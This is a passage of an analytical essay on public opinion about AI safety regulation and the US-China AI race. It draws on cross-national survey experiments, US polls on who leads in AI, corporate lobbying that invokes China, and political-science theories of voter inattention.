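Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used an experiment to find out what people prefer when they have to make trade-offs. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

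The survey software combined these features at random. A respondent might have to choose between national rules written by a government to promote innovation and international rules written by companies to protect people. Each respondent made nine such choices, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war. Because the combinations were random, the researchers could calculate how much each feature affected people's choices.

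Across the seven countries, respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time against 44%. The effect was roughly four times as large as that of either of the other features. It also understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. If the safety proposal won half the time in those pairs, it must have won about 60% of the time when the aims differed:

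(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.50) / 0.57 ≈ 0.61

That is a clear preference, but much weaker than the 8 in 10 in Fox's poll. The experiment covered other countries and made people weigh safety against other features, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the experiment suggests that many people who favour safety when asked a simple question would trade some of it for something else they want.

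The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. The 2,036 Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05). It is therefore unclear whether the Chinese public puts safety first, though nothing in the result suggests that it prefers innovation. On a separate question, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may place more weight on technology-driven growth.

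The experiment included no question about beating another country, so it shows how people weigh safety against innovation in general. Americans might rate innovation higher if told that the alternative was Chinese innovation. Ideology on a left-right scale made no difference to preferences about the design of regulation. Perceived risk mattered more, and respondents who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. Those with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured it less strongly. If officials mostly talk to people like that, they may underestimate how much caution the wider public wants.

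### Rules at home and agreements abroad

Support for restraint at home is much stronger than support for coordination with other countries. It can even extend to a pause, depending on the options a poll offers. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 adults, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered slowing down as a separate option, only 30% wanted to stop. Many people who accept a pause would probably settle for slower development. Neither question specified whether China would pause too, and a joint pause would reduce the US lead much less than a unilateral one.

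In a May 2026 Fox poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination, while about 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence. The same voters differed little by party on protecting the public interest, which 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put before innovation. Domestic rules can apparently attract support from both parties more easily than international coordination.

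AIPI's June survey was somewhat more favourable, with 55% supporting coordination on standards and 26% opposing it. But the question was only about coordination with allies, not China, and the measure had less support in both parties than any of the other 14 AIPI compared. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and people in the other five countries preferred international ones. The American and Chinese publics, whose countries' agreement would matter most, are thus the least interested in regulating AI internationally.

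Third Way found that 69% of Americans wanted to work with China on shared interests. America's New Majority Project reported that Americans doubt China would comply with an agreement on AI, which is probably one reason they hesitate to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute's respondents ranked international scientific organisations first among the bodies that should decide how advanced AI develops. This may be because people find it easier to trust scientists from many countries than a promise from the Chinese government.

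The most relevant poll on a treaty concerns weapons rather than AI in general. The University of Maryland gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill people without human intervention. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments for the treaty convincing, compared with 60% to 64% for the arguments against, which included the claim that restraint by the United States and its allies could give enemies an advantage. After hearing both sides, 74% supported the treaty, with no significant difference between the parties. The proposal included an international agency to enforce the ban, which may have reassured people who doubted that other countries would comply.

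## The view that an inattentive public leaves leaders free to invoke the race

Some observers see the race with China mainly as an argument among politicians, company executives and security experts. They think voters pay too little attention to punish a leader who cites China to block a safety rule, or to reward one who doesn't. If they are right, Americans may sincerely tell pollsters that they want to win, or to be careful, without their answers constraining leaders.

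Many who hold this view also think the race is exaggerated. The two claims are separate, since leaders could just as easily invoke a real race before an inattentive public. They are related because exaggerating is easier when few people check what leaders say.

### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of AI, argued in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the race for global dominance through artificial general intelligence (AGI) is largely a Western story. AGI means AI that can match or outperform people at most intellectual tasks. His main argument, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and almost nobody outside the West describes AI in these terms.

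In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI, wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and that China's leaders had not made it a national target. The government was instead promoting the use of AI across the economy to help the country move away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that American companies were racing one another to AGI and using China as the justification. They accepted that the two countries compete in AI and expected the rivalry to continue.

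The journalist Garrison Lovely had made a narrower argument in November 2024, just after the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A commission member had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely wrote that the commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendation, and offered no evidence that China was trying to build it. Reuters printed the remark unchallenged in a 300-word story that far more people would read than the report.

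Lovely also looked up the 2017 Chinese plan that American officials often cite, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its target for the size of the industry was 1 trillion yuan, only slightly above what market analysts were already forecasting for China. Lovely thought this looked like ordinary industrial policy. Lovely argued that people who said China was racing should have to show why, but did not claim to know that it wasn't.

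China's intentions could have changed since then, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still judged in October 2026, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. The word "fiction" fits only that race. China is competing in chips, drones and commercial AI, and a voter who wants America to stay ahead in those has not been misled.

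Lovely compared the talk of a race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. The comparison supports Lovely's point about evidence, but it fits poorly with the idea that leaders depend on public inattention. The missile gap was a campaign issue that helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency, so at least some voters were paying attention but had the facts wrong.

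### How companies use the argument

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, follows the argument through a decade of lobbying. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill on safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals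 for the AI Action Plan, including as a reason to relax copyright rules.

Companies with opposite interests both invoke the race with China. Anthropic has called for tighter export controls so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Biden administration's policy was closer to Anthropic's position and the Trump administration's to Nvidia's, and both cited the race. If the race can justify both withholding chips and selling them, something else must be deciding the policy, and Transformer points to the companies and investors with access to each administration. A more innocent explanation is that people may sincerely share a goal but disagree about how to reach it.

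Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the article names among the influences on Biden's policy. The article discloses the funding, and much of its evidence consists of public statements that anyone can look up.

Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this concern before the current AI boom. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), he and Cave warned that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. A government whose rival announces a race has reason to compete, even if it had other plans.

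### The Regulation Sacrifice

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) leaves open whether there is a race and asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win it. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would. This belief makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, safety rules slow companies substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance.

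Abiri thinks all of these assumptions are false. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would give up lasting protection for a temporary advantage. Companies can benefit from clear rules because they then know what they will be liable for. Weaker oversight would make it easier for adversaries to spread disinformation in the near term and for small groups to build biological weapons later. In the long term, countries racing to AGI might deploy systems they could not control.

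The point about short leads is the most persuasive, but it depends on how AI develops. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose a race, think AI could speed up its own improvement so much that one state gains a decisive advantage. In that case a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. They still think racing is a mistake, because the winner might lose control of its AI.

If the Regulation Sacrifice fails as a security policy, something else must explain its popularity. Abiri argues that it suits companies that want freedom from oversight, politicians who want a simple story, and "a public primed to see competition everywhere". On this account, the public is receptive to the idea of a race as well as inattentive, which fits the high ratings that RAND's respondents gave to American leadership.

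Citing competition with China is not always enough to get a proposal into law, even on subjects few voters follow. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a larger bill. Supporters ran advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare. State attorneys general from both parties, whose own powers were at stake, opposed the ban, and it did not become law.

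### Answers without settled opinions

The claim that the public is too inattentive to matter has a long history in political science. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) examined the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides from one interview to the next. One question was whether the government should leave areas like electric power and housing to private business. People's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as they predicted those in 1958. If people had gradually been changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers less well.

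In Converse's explanation, known as the black-and-white model, a minority had firm opinions on this question and kept them, while everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. Suppose that 250 people in a sample of 1,000 have firm opinions, divided equally between support and opposition, and the other 750 toss coins. Each interview will find about 500 people in favor of the policy, so the totals will show a stable, evenly divided public even though about 375 people, half of the coin-tossers, change sides between any two interviews.

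Most polls on AI and China publish only totals, so a steady majority for American leadership or for safety could hide the same kind of turnover in individual answers. Some turnover is likely, since many people in Pew's June survey could not say which country was ahead.

A 1974 reply to Converse, *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, used the same interviews and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. People's answers can vary even when their attitudes are real. Someone who cares about both AI safety and the US lead over China might pick safety one month and the lead the next, depending on what she had just read.

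Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) turned this idea into a general theory. People rarely have a fixed attitude on a specific issue, but they remember bits of argument for and against. When an interviewer asks, they answer from whatever comes to mind first. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes the stages of this "Receive-Accept-Sample" model. The more attention people pay, the more political messages they receive. They accept a message unless they know enough to see that it conflicts with their values. When asked a question, they sample from the messages they have accepted.

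The model has a surprising consequence for who is easiest to persuade. A message can change someone's mind only if the person both receives it and accepts it:

chance of changing = chance of receiving × chance of accepting

People with a moderate interest in politics may be the most open to political leaders' arguments, because people with little interest rarely hear them and people with a strong interest are better able to counter them. Suppose a senator who used to favour safety tests starts arguing that tests would help China. To use invented figures, a voter who ignores politics might have a 10% chance of hearing the argument and a 90% chance of accepting it if she does, so the chance that it changes her mind is 9%. For a voter with a moderate interest, the figures might be 50% and 60%, which gives 30%. For one who follows politics closely, they might be 90% and 20%, which gives 18%.

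Zaller's theory also predicts that when leaders of both parties agree, the people who pay most attention will share the leaders' view most strongly, because they have heard it most often. RAND found that people more familiar with AI placed more importance on American leadership. This fits the prediction but supports it only weakly, because people can know AI well and pay little attention to politics.

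Zaller later qualified the theory in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, concluding that the book had overstated the importance of survey answers that elites induce and understated the importance of opinions that elites cannot easily shape. Opinions about data centres are a good example of the latter. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres near them, and 8% liked them for it. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them, although a Republican president was promoting data centres as essential to winning the race.

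### Who decides when voters are not watching

Weak public opinion doesn't by itself explain who gets their way. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains this through a study of the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Company managers care a great deal about these rules, but almost no one else is interested in them. In each country, managers largely got the rules they wanted, whichever parties were in power.

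Culpepper attributes this to the advantages managers have when few voters care. They can pay for skilled lobbyists. Legislators and reporters defer to their expertise, since nobody else seems to understand the subject. And governments often leave the details to working groups that include company representatives. These advantages shrink once voters care, because politicians can then win votes by opposing business. Culpepper contrasts this with executive pay, which angered the public and left managers with much less control over the result.

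Safety testing for AI models looks more like takeover law than executive pay, because it is technical, and the companies know most about it and would bear the costs. Suppose a congressional district has 300,000 voters, of whom 70% favour mandatory tests and 30% oppose them, and one in a hundred on each side would change their vote over the issue. A congresswoman who blocks the tests loses 2,100 votes and gains 900. The net loss of 1,200 could make her lose a very close election, but hardly any other. If she supports the tests, an industry group may spend millions on her opponent. Transformer reports that the super PAC Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI.

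If this view is right, leaders will lose no votes by refusing restraint on AI, and organised interests will decide policy. Citing China makes refusing even easier, because a congresswoman who sides with the companies can give a patriotic reason to anyone who does ask.

However, quiet politics can favour a small group of experts as much as an industry. The export controls of October 2022 cost Nvidia sales, and the Biden administration introduced them a month before ChatGPT came out, when few voters were thinking about AI. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, traces them to a handful of officials and advisers who had worked together at a research centre and in the White House.

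A politician may also worry about voters who are not paying attention yet. If an AI system caused a disaster, an opponent could run an advertisement about her vote against safety tests. She might also fear blame for a vote that appeared to help China. Both fears can influence her even though no poll shows AI deciding elections. The companies evidently thought that voters who heard the argument about the race could be useful to them. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, bought television and Facebook advertisements about the race, and the website against the California bill urged people to contact their representatives.

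### How inattention could help coordination

Low salience could instead make it easier for leaders to negotiate with China. To get an agreement with a distrusted rival, officials have to offer something, and opponents at home can call any offer weakness. This accusation does less political damage when fewer people are paying attention. Officials can explore an idea, drop it if the other side isn't serious, and announce only what works.

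American leaders have negotiated secretly with rivals in more dangerous circumstances. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession he did not want to defend in public. In 1971 Henry Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing to prepare President Nixon's visit. A public debate about whether to trust Mao's government might have prevented the visit.

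Cooperation with China on AI also faces a hostile audience. The poll by America's New Majority Project found that most Americans doubt China would keep an agreement on AI. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI in 2026, at an event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, according to Transformer. The head of the American Edge Project claimed that American lawmakers were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, argued publicly for American dominance, writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. He was still able to prepare negotiations with China. *The Wall Street Journal* reported at about the same time that the two countries were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

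Companies also have less reason to obstruct this kind of coordination. A hotline for AI accidents does not burden them, whereas mandatory testing could delay their products. Low public attention could therefore weaken restraint even as it makes coordination easier. If so, a surge of attention would make it harder for leaders to refuse safety rules and riskier for them to negotiate with Beijing.

The argument is strongest for modest arrangements. A hotline needs no vote in Congress, but a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and senators cannot ratify one in secret. A later president can also abandon a quiet understanding with few people noticing. Public attention has sometimes pushed rivals to cooperate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, after years of public alarm about radioactive fallout. American voters may also be less hostile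 to cooperation than officials fear, since most respondents in Third Way's poll were open to working with China.

### How much voters care about AI

Both predictions assume that salience is low, but whether it is low depends on how pollsters measure it. For *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,062 adults, including 3,917 registered voters, from 28 September to 4 October. Of the registered voters, 44% said AI was very important to their vote in the midterm elections, and 84% said the same of the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, about level with gun policy and the size of the federal government. The share calling AI very important was higher among voters supporting Democratic candidates (54%) than among those supporting Republicans (34%).

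The 44% of voters who called AI very important could say the same of as many other issues as they liked. The percentages for all 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. For many of the 44%, AI was one important issue among several.

AI ranks much lower when people have to choose their top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument* in late May and early June. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, although 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. This means that only about 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, hardly more than the share among all voters. Even fear of extinction apparently does little to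 make people vote on AI, although some respondents may not have meant their answer about extinction very seriously.

A May 2026 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution ranked AI 29th among the issues most important to Americans, based on a survey by the Democratic pollster David Shor. The post compared AI with social media, which Americans had disliked for ten years without any meaningful political action.

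By the November election, AI seemed to matter more to voters. In the Voter Poll, a large survey of people voting in the midterms, 23% called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were still not the most crucial issue, as about nine in ten voters considered the cost of living at least a major factor and about as many said the same of government corruption.

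*Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the last days of the campaign, in which 42% of registered voters called limiting the construction of data centres very important or their most important issue. But when voters named the top issue for their vote, 48% chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which leaves at most 13% for all other issues, including AI.

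The salience of AI probably rose in 2026, but these polls cannot show by how much because their questions were too different. AI placed 29th in May, when respondents named their two top issues, and was a major factor for over half of voters in November. Naming something as a top-two issue is a much harder test than calling it a major factor, and the November question included data centres, which can matter to people who have no opinion about AI.

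None of these polls measured how much the contest with China matters to voters. Pew's list included foreign policy, which 57% called very important, but that covers the war with Iran and much else. The closest evidence is the AP-NORC poll, in which competing with China came last among six goals for AI policy. That suggests the contest matters less to voters than AI in general, although rating a goal for the government is not the same as voting on it.

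Local data centres are an easier issue to vote on than a race with China. Candidates such as Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centres central to their campaigns, CBS News reports. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner that September argued that blaming China would not save Republicans from a voter revolt against AI. Companies say they need data centres to stay ahead of China, so voters who oppose the centres can slow the race without having an opinion about China. By Culpepper's reasoning, the industry should now find it harder to get its way on data centres than on safety tests or chip licences, which few voters follow.

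## What people know about the competition and who is ahead

Most Americans think countries are competing over AI, but fewer can say how their own is doing. Gallup surveyed American adults in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to strengthen America's position in AI and other technologies. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way. Asked about US progress in AI development, 34% said the country was keeping pace with others, 22% said it was falling behind, 12% said it was moving ahead, and 32% were unsure. So at least 17% of the sample agreed that there was a competition but were unsure how the United States was doing.

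People were more certain about policy than about the facts. Only 11% were unsure whether the government should keep safety rules if they slowed AI development, and 97% agreed that AI should be subject to some rules. 42% wanted the country to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies, 19% with a few close allies and 14% alone.

The 85% is probably the best available figure for awareness, but it may be somewhat too high. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements, and this one was about global competition, so a person could agree without having heard anything about China. The statement also described AI development as a contest, which some people reject. In American Compass' *AI and China Survey* (2026), a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters for a conservative think tank, a quarter chose the answer that AI is not a "race" and that everyone benefits from technological progress. Many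 of them had presumably heard of the competition but disliked the word. Nobody appears to have asked Americans directly whether they have heard that the United States and China are competing in AI.

The Gallup survey also found that only 15% of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). Semafor compared this with a 1965 Gallup poll in which nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of the Soviet Union in space.

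That comparison may exaggerate the change, because the 1965 figure was about who was ahead at the time and the 15% is about the future. The 12% who said the country was "moving ahead" are not a perfect match either, because a country can lead while losing ground. If the United States' lead shrank from a year to six months, someone who knew it was ahead could reasonably answer "falling behind". People in 1965 were not necessarily better informed, either. A Soviet cosmonaut made the first spacewalk in March of that year, so some of the Americans who thought they were ahead may just have been more confident in their country.

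In June 2026, 68% of Americans described themselves as very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier, according to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026). They may mean that they know how to use a chatbot, which doesn't require knowing anything about China.

### Who Americans think is ahead

In the same month, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the US or China was more advanced in developing AI. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) also let them answer that the two were about equally advanced or that they were not sure. Three times as many people chose China as chose the United States.

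| Group | US more advanced | About equal | China more advanced | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12% | 18% | 36% | 33% |
| Men | 18% | 22% | 31% | 29% |
| Women | 7% | 14% | 41% | 37% |
| Republicans and leaners | 17% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Democrats and leaners | 9% | 16% | 43% | 32% |
| Use AI chatbots | 16% | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| Do not use AI chatbots | 9% | 16% | 36% | 38% |

Among the two-thirds who gave an opinion, 55% put China ahead and 18% the United States. No group in the table put America first.

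Chatbot users were 10 percentage points less likely than other people to be unsure who is ahead. They were more likely to say "the US" or "about equal", and equally likely to say China. Using chatbots may teach people about American models, since the best-known chatbots are American. But users probably also differ from non-users in age and education, and the table does not separate these influences.

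Democrats were more likely than Republicans to name China, but the two groups were about equally likely to be unsure, so the gap seems to have little to do with knowledge. Democrats may have a lower opinion of how the country is doing under a Republican president, although Pew did not ask for reasons.

President Trump said in June that the United States was leading China "by a lot", and on 23 July, the day Pew published its results, he said "We're leading China. We want to keep it that way", according to Seth and Quaggin in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*. Yet only 17% of Republicans told Pew that the United States was ahead, so most do not seem to have taken their view from him. One reason may be that the administration's supporters have heard mixed messages. In the same week as Trump's June remark, his former AI adviser David Sacks warned on television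 that too much regulation could lose the race to China.

Pew Research Center also asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Of the respondents, 22% said extremely important, 21% very, 34% somewhat, 13% not too and 9% not at all. The share who said extremely or very important rose with age, from 26% of people under 30 to 56% of those 65 and over. It was 50% among men and 36% among women, and 50% among people with a bachelor's degree and 39% among those without one.

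Women and Democrats were the most likely to say China is ahead, but they placed less importance on American leadership than men and Republicans did. These results don't suggest that fear of being behind makes people keener to catch up. However, they only compare groups, and the women who think China is ahead could still be the ones who care most about leading.

The belief that China leads also makes it harder to interpret polls that ask people to choose between caution and keeping the lead. Change Research assumed that America was ahead when it asked about rules that might cede the lead to China. People who think China is already ahead would see no lead to give up by choosing the rules, which may explain part of the majority for caution. The same belief could also lead people to oppose the rules because they think America has to hurry. A pollster could test for these effects by asking the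 same people who is ahead and whether they favor the rules.

### What "ahead" could mean

Pew did not define "more advanced", and the two countries lead in different areas, so whether the 36% are wrong depends on what they were thinking of.

The United States' clearest advantage is in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the US has added about seven times as much as China since 2022. The US is also well ahead in investment and in building data centres, according to SiliconANGLE's April 2026 summary of Stanford's AI Index.

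American and Chinese models are closer in performance. The index found them constantly trading places at the top of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at a few percentage points.

Such a small gap in points is compatible with the six-month American lead that researchers estimated in November. Suppose the best American model answers 90% of a test correctly, the best Chinese model answers 87%, and the best American model six months ago also answered 87%. The Chinese model is then both 3 points and six months behind. When a test becomes easy for every leading model, their scores bunch together, so the gap in points can look trivial even if the gap in time stays the same.

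When Pew asked in June, either "the US" or "about equal" was a defensible answer judging by each country's best models, and 30% of adults gave one of the two. By the end of the year, "the US" was the better answer. Judging by computing power, it was the right answer throughout.

Other measures favour China, so no single ranking can settle who is ahead. SiliconANGLE lists patents, scientific publications and autonomous robots as areas where China leads. The best models that anyone can download and run on their own machines are also Chinese, and these may be more useful to a programmer in Nairobi or Jakarta than a slightly better model behind a paywall. Some Pentagon officials think China is ahead in combat drones. Another measure is adoption, meaning how widely factories, hospitals and offices use AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say China's government has put much of its effort there.

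A respondent who answers "China" after watching videos of Chinese robots doing somersaults may therefore know something true. But few people have probably weighed these measures. YouGov's May 2026 survey suggests that many instead have a general impression of the two countries. Asked which was more advanced scientifically, 33% said China, 29% said the United States and 20% said they were about the same. A person who thinks of China as strong in science, trains and electric cars could easily assume that it is also ahead in AI. On AI research itself, 25% of respondents could not rate the United States and 30% could not rate China.

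Pew's results do not distinguish people who say China is ahead because of the attention DeepSeek received from those who say so because of robots. To separate the two groups, a survey would have to name the measure, for example by asking which country has the most capable chatbots or makes the most advanced chips. Such questions would have correct answers, but none of the major polls on the competition has included one.

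### Opinion in other countries

The largest international survey on which country leads in AI produced a very different result for the United States. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), published by Politico on 15 June, reports that people saw China as the leader in every country except the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam.

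Wilkins, in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*, gives figures for several of them:

| Country | US ahead | China ahead |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 24% |
| Mexico | 36% | 49% |
| Canada | 27% | 40% |
| France | 27% | 40% |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 44% |

In Germany, 23% saw the United States as dominant. The Next Web says a clear majority in all 11 countries thought China was ahead, but in the four countries in the table less than half did. About a third of Canadians and French people named neither country. Wilkins makes the opposite mistake about Americans, taking the 51% to mean that nearly half had a low opinion of their own country, when a quarter of them had said they didn't know.

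Public First found that 51% of Americans thought their country was ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the 12% that Pew found within a few weeks of that survey. The answer options explain part of the gap. Public First's American figures add up to 100% without an "about equal" group, whereas 18% chose that answer in Pew's survey. But even if all of those people had chosen the United States instead, Pew's figure would have risen only to 30%. To match Public First's result, the share naming China would also have had to fall from 36% to 24%, which removing the "about equal" option could not have caused.

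The rest of the difference must come from the wording, the samples or both. News reports describe Public First's question as being about "capability and innovation" or about which country is the "dominant" AI superpower. "Dominant" might make people think of rich companies such as Google and OpenAI, and "more advanced" of technology in general. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since Public First found something similar in February 2026, when it surveyed 10,289 people in five countries. Politico's *Poll: Trump era tilts US allies toward Beijing* (2026) reports that a majority of the Americans in that survey rated American technology above Chinese technology, even in AI.

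The 39-point difference between two serious polls is good evidence that many people have no firm belief about which country leads, since people who knew the answer would give it under either wording. Pew's poll better estimates how many Americans would give each answer without being prompted by words like "dominant", because Pew recruits its panel at random and let people call the countries equal. But neither figure is enough on its own to show what Americans believe.

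The two Public First surveys had similar results outside the United States. In February, more people in Canada, Germany, France and Britain expected China than the United States to develop the first superintelligent AI. The Next Web attributes this to headlines about cheap and capable Chinese models. Politics may matter as well. The February survey took place after Trump had threatened to impose tariffs on these allies and annex Greenland, and about half of the respondents in these countries thought China was rapidly becoming a more consequential superpower. That belief was especially common among people who no longer saw the United States as a force for good. Some of them may have answered questions about American technology based on their opinion of the country under Trump.

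People who say China leads do not necessarily prefer its products. Respondents in the June survey trusted their own country's models most, followed by Japan's and then America's. China's drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Most people who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Chinese opinion

GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists all 15 countries, and China is not among them. No published survey appears to have asked people in China whether their country or the United States leads in AI.

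The nearest substitute is an online survey of 2,000 adults that the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing conducted in July and September 2025. CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports that 7.65% named technological competition as the most important factor in relations with the United States, compared with 51.95% for economic and trade interests, 28.30% for ideological differences and 10.30% for military security.

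Nearly 79% of respondents nevertheless agreed that American strategy was to contain China's development and rise, while about 13% agreed that the United States wanted healthy competition. About 44% considered a technological blockade of China a high or very high threat, compared with about 30% for AI that escapes human control, a category that included general AI and superintelligence. The question about a blockade did not mention export controls on chips, though they are the obvious example.

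Respondents also expected China to improve most in military strength and technological innovation, and those aged 18 to 44 were the most optimistic about both. The survey does not show whether respondents think China is already ahead or still behind but catching up fast.

The Chinese answers fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the race is largely a Western story, because few respondents put technology at the centre of the US-China relationship and many saw technology as something the United States was denying them. But the fit is loose, because someone worried about chip controls might have chosen "economic and trade interests", and the survey did not offer a race as an answer. Online samples in China also tend to miss older and rural people, even when researchers set quotas for age and region, as CISS did. The common answer that America wants to contain China is also the government's view,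 so respondents may have chosen it partly because it was safe.

### DeepSeek, Nvidia and chip controls

Questions about particular companies give a better idea of what Americans know, because people have either heard of a company or not. The most famous event in the competition so far was DeepSeek's rise to the top of the app stores in late January 2025. About two weeks later, Morning Consult polled 2,076 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found that 57% had never heard of DeepSeek, compared with 19% for ChatGPT. Another 26% had heard of DeepSeek but didn't know much about it, 10% were somewhat familiar with it and 7% were familiar.

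Awareness of DeepSeek hardly changed in the following year. In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, asked 2,187 registered voters which companies on a list they had heard of. DeepSeek was ticked by 42%, compared with 43% who had at least heard of it in the earlier poll. The questions differed in form, so awareness could have moved a little either way. The Caltech researchers also listed an invented company, Moros, which only 1.8% claimed to have heard of, so few people can have been ticking names at random.

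In the same survey, 96% had heard of Google, 96% of Amazon, 74% of OpenAI, 54% of Nvidia and 47% of Anthropic. Voters aged 18 to 30 were 29 points more likely than those aged 65 and over to have heard of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies. The youngest group also cares least about American leadership in Pew's survey, so knowing of DeepSeek evidently doesn't make young people support the race.

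Awareness of AI companies is a poor guide to which country people think is ahead. Men were about 12 points more likely than women to know DeepSeek and 25 points more likely to know Nvidia, and in Pew's survey they were more likely to say the United States was ahead. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to know the two companies, by 8 and 7 points respectively, but they were less likely to say the United States was ahead.

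Almost half of voters had not heard of Nvidia, although the argument over export controls is largely about its chips. Pollsters have still asked about the controls repeatedly, usually giving respondents the facts first. Morning Consult's 2025 poll told people that China relied on advanced chips designed in the United States and asked whether the country should restrict sales. Of those asked, 73% agreed, 10% disagreed and 18% had no opinion. The question did not mention that the government had been restricting sales since 2022, so voters who wanted to keep the existing rules would have given the same answer as voters who did not know there were any.

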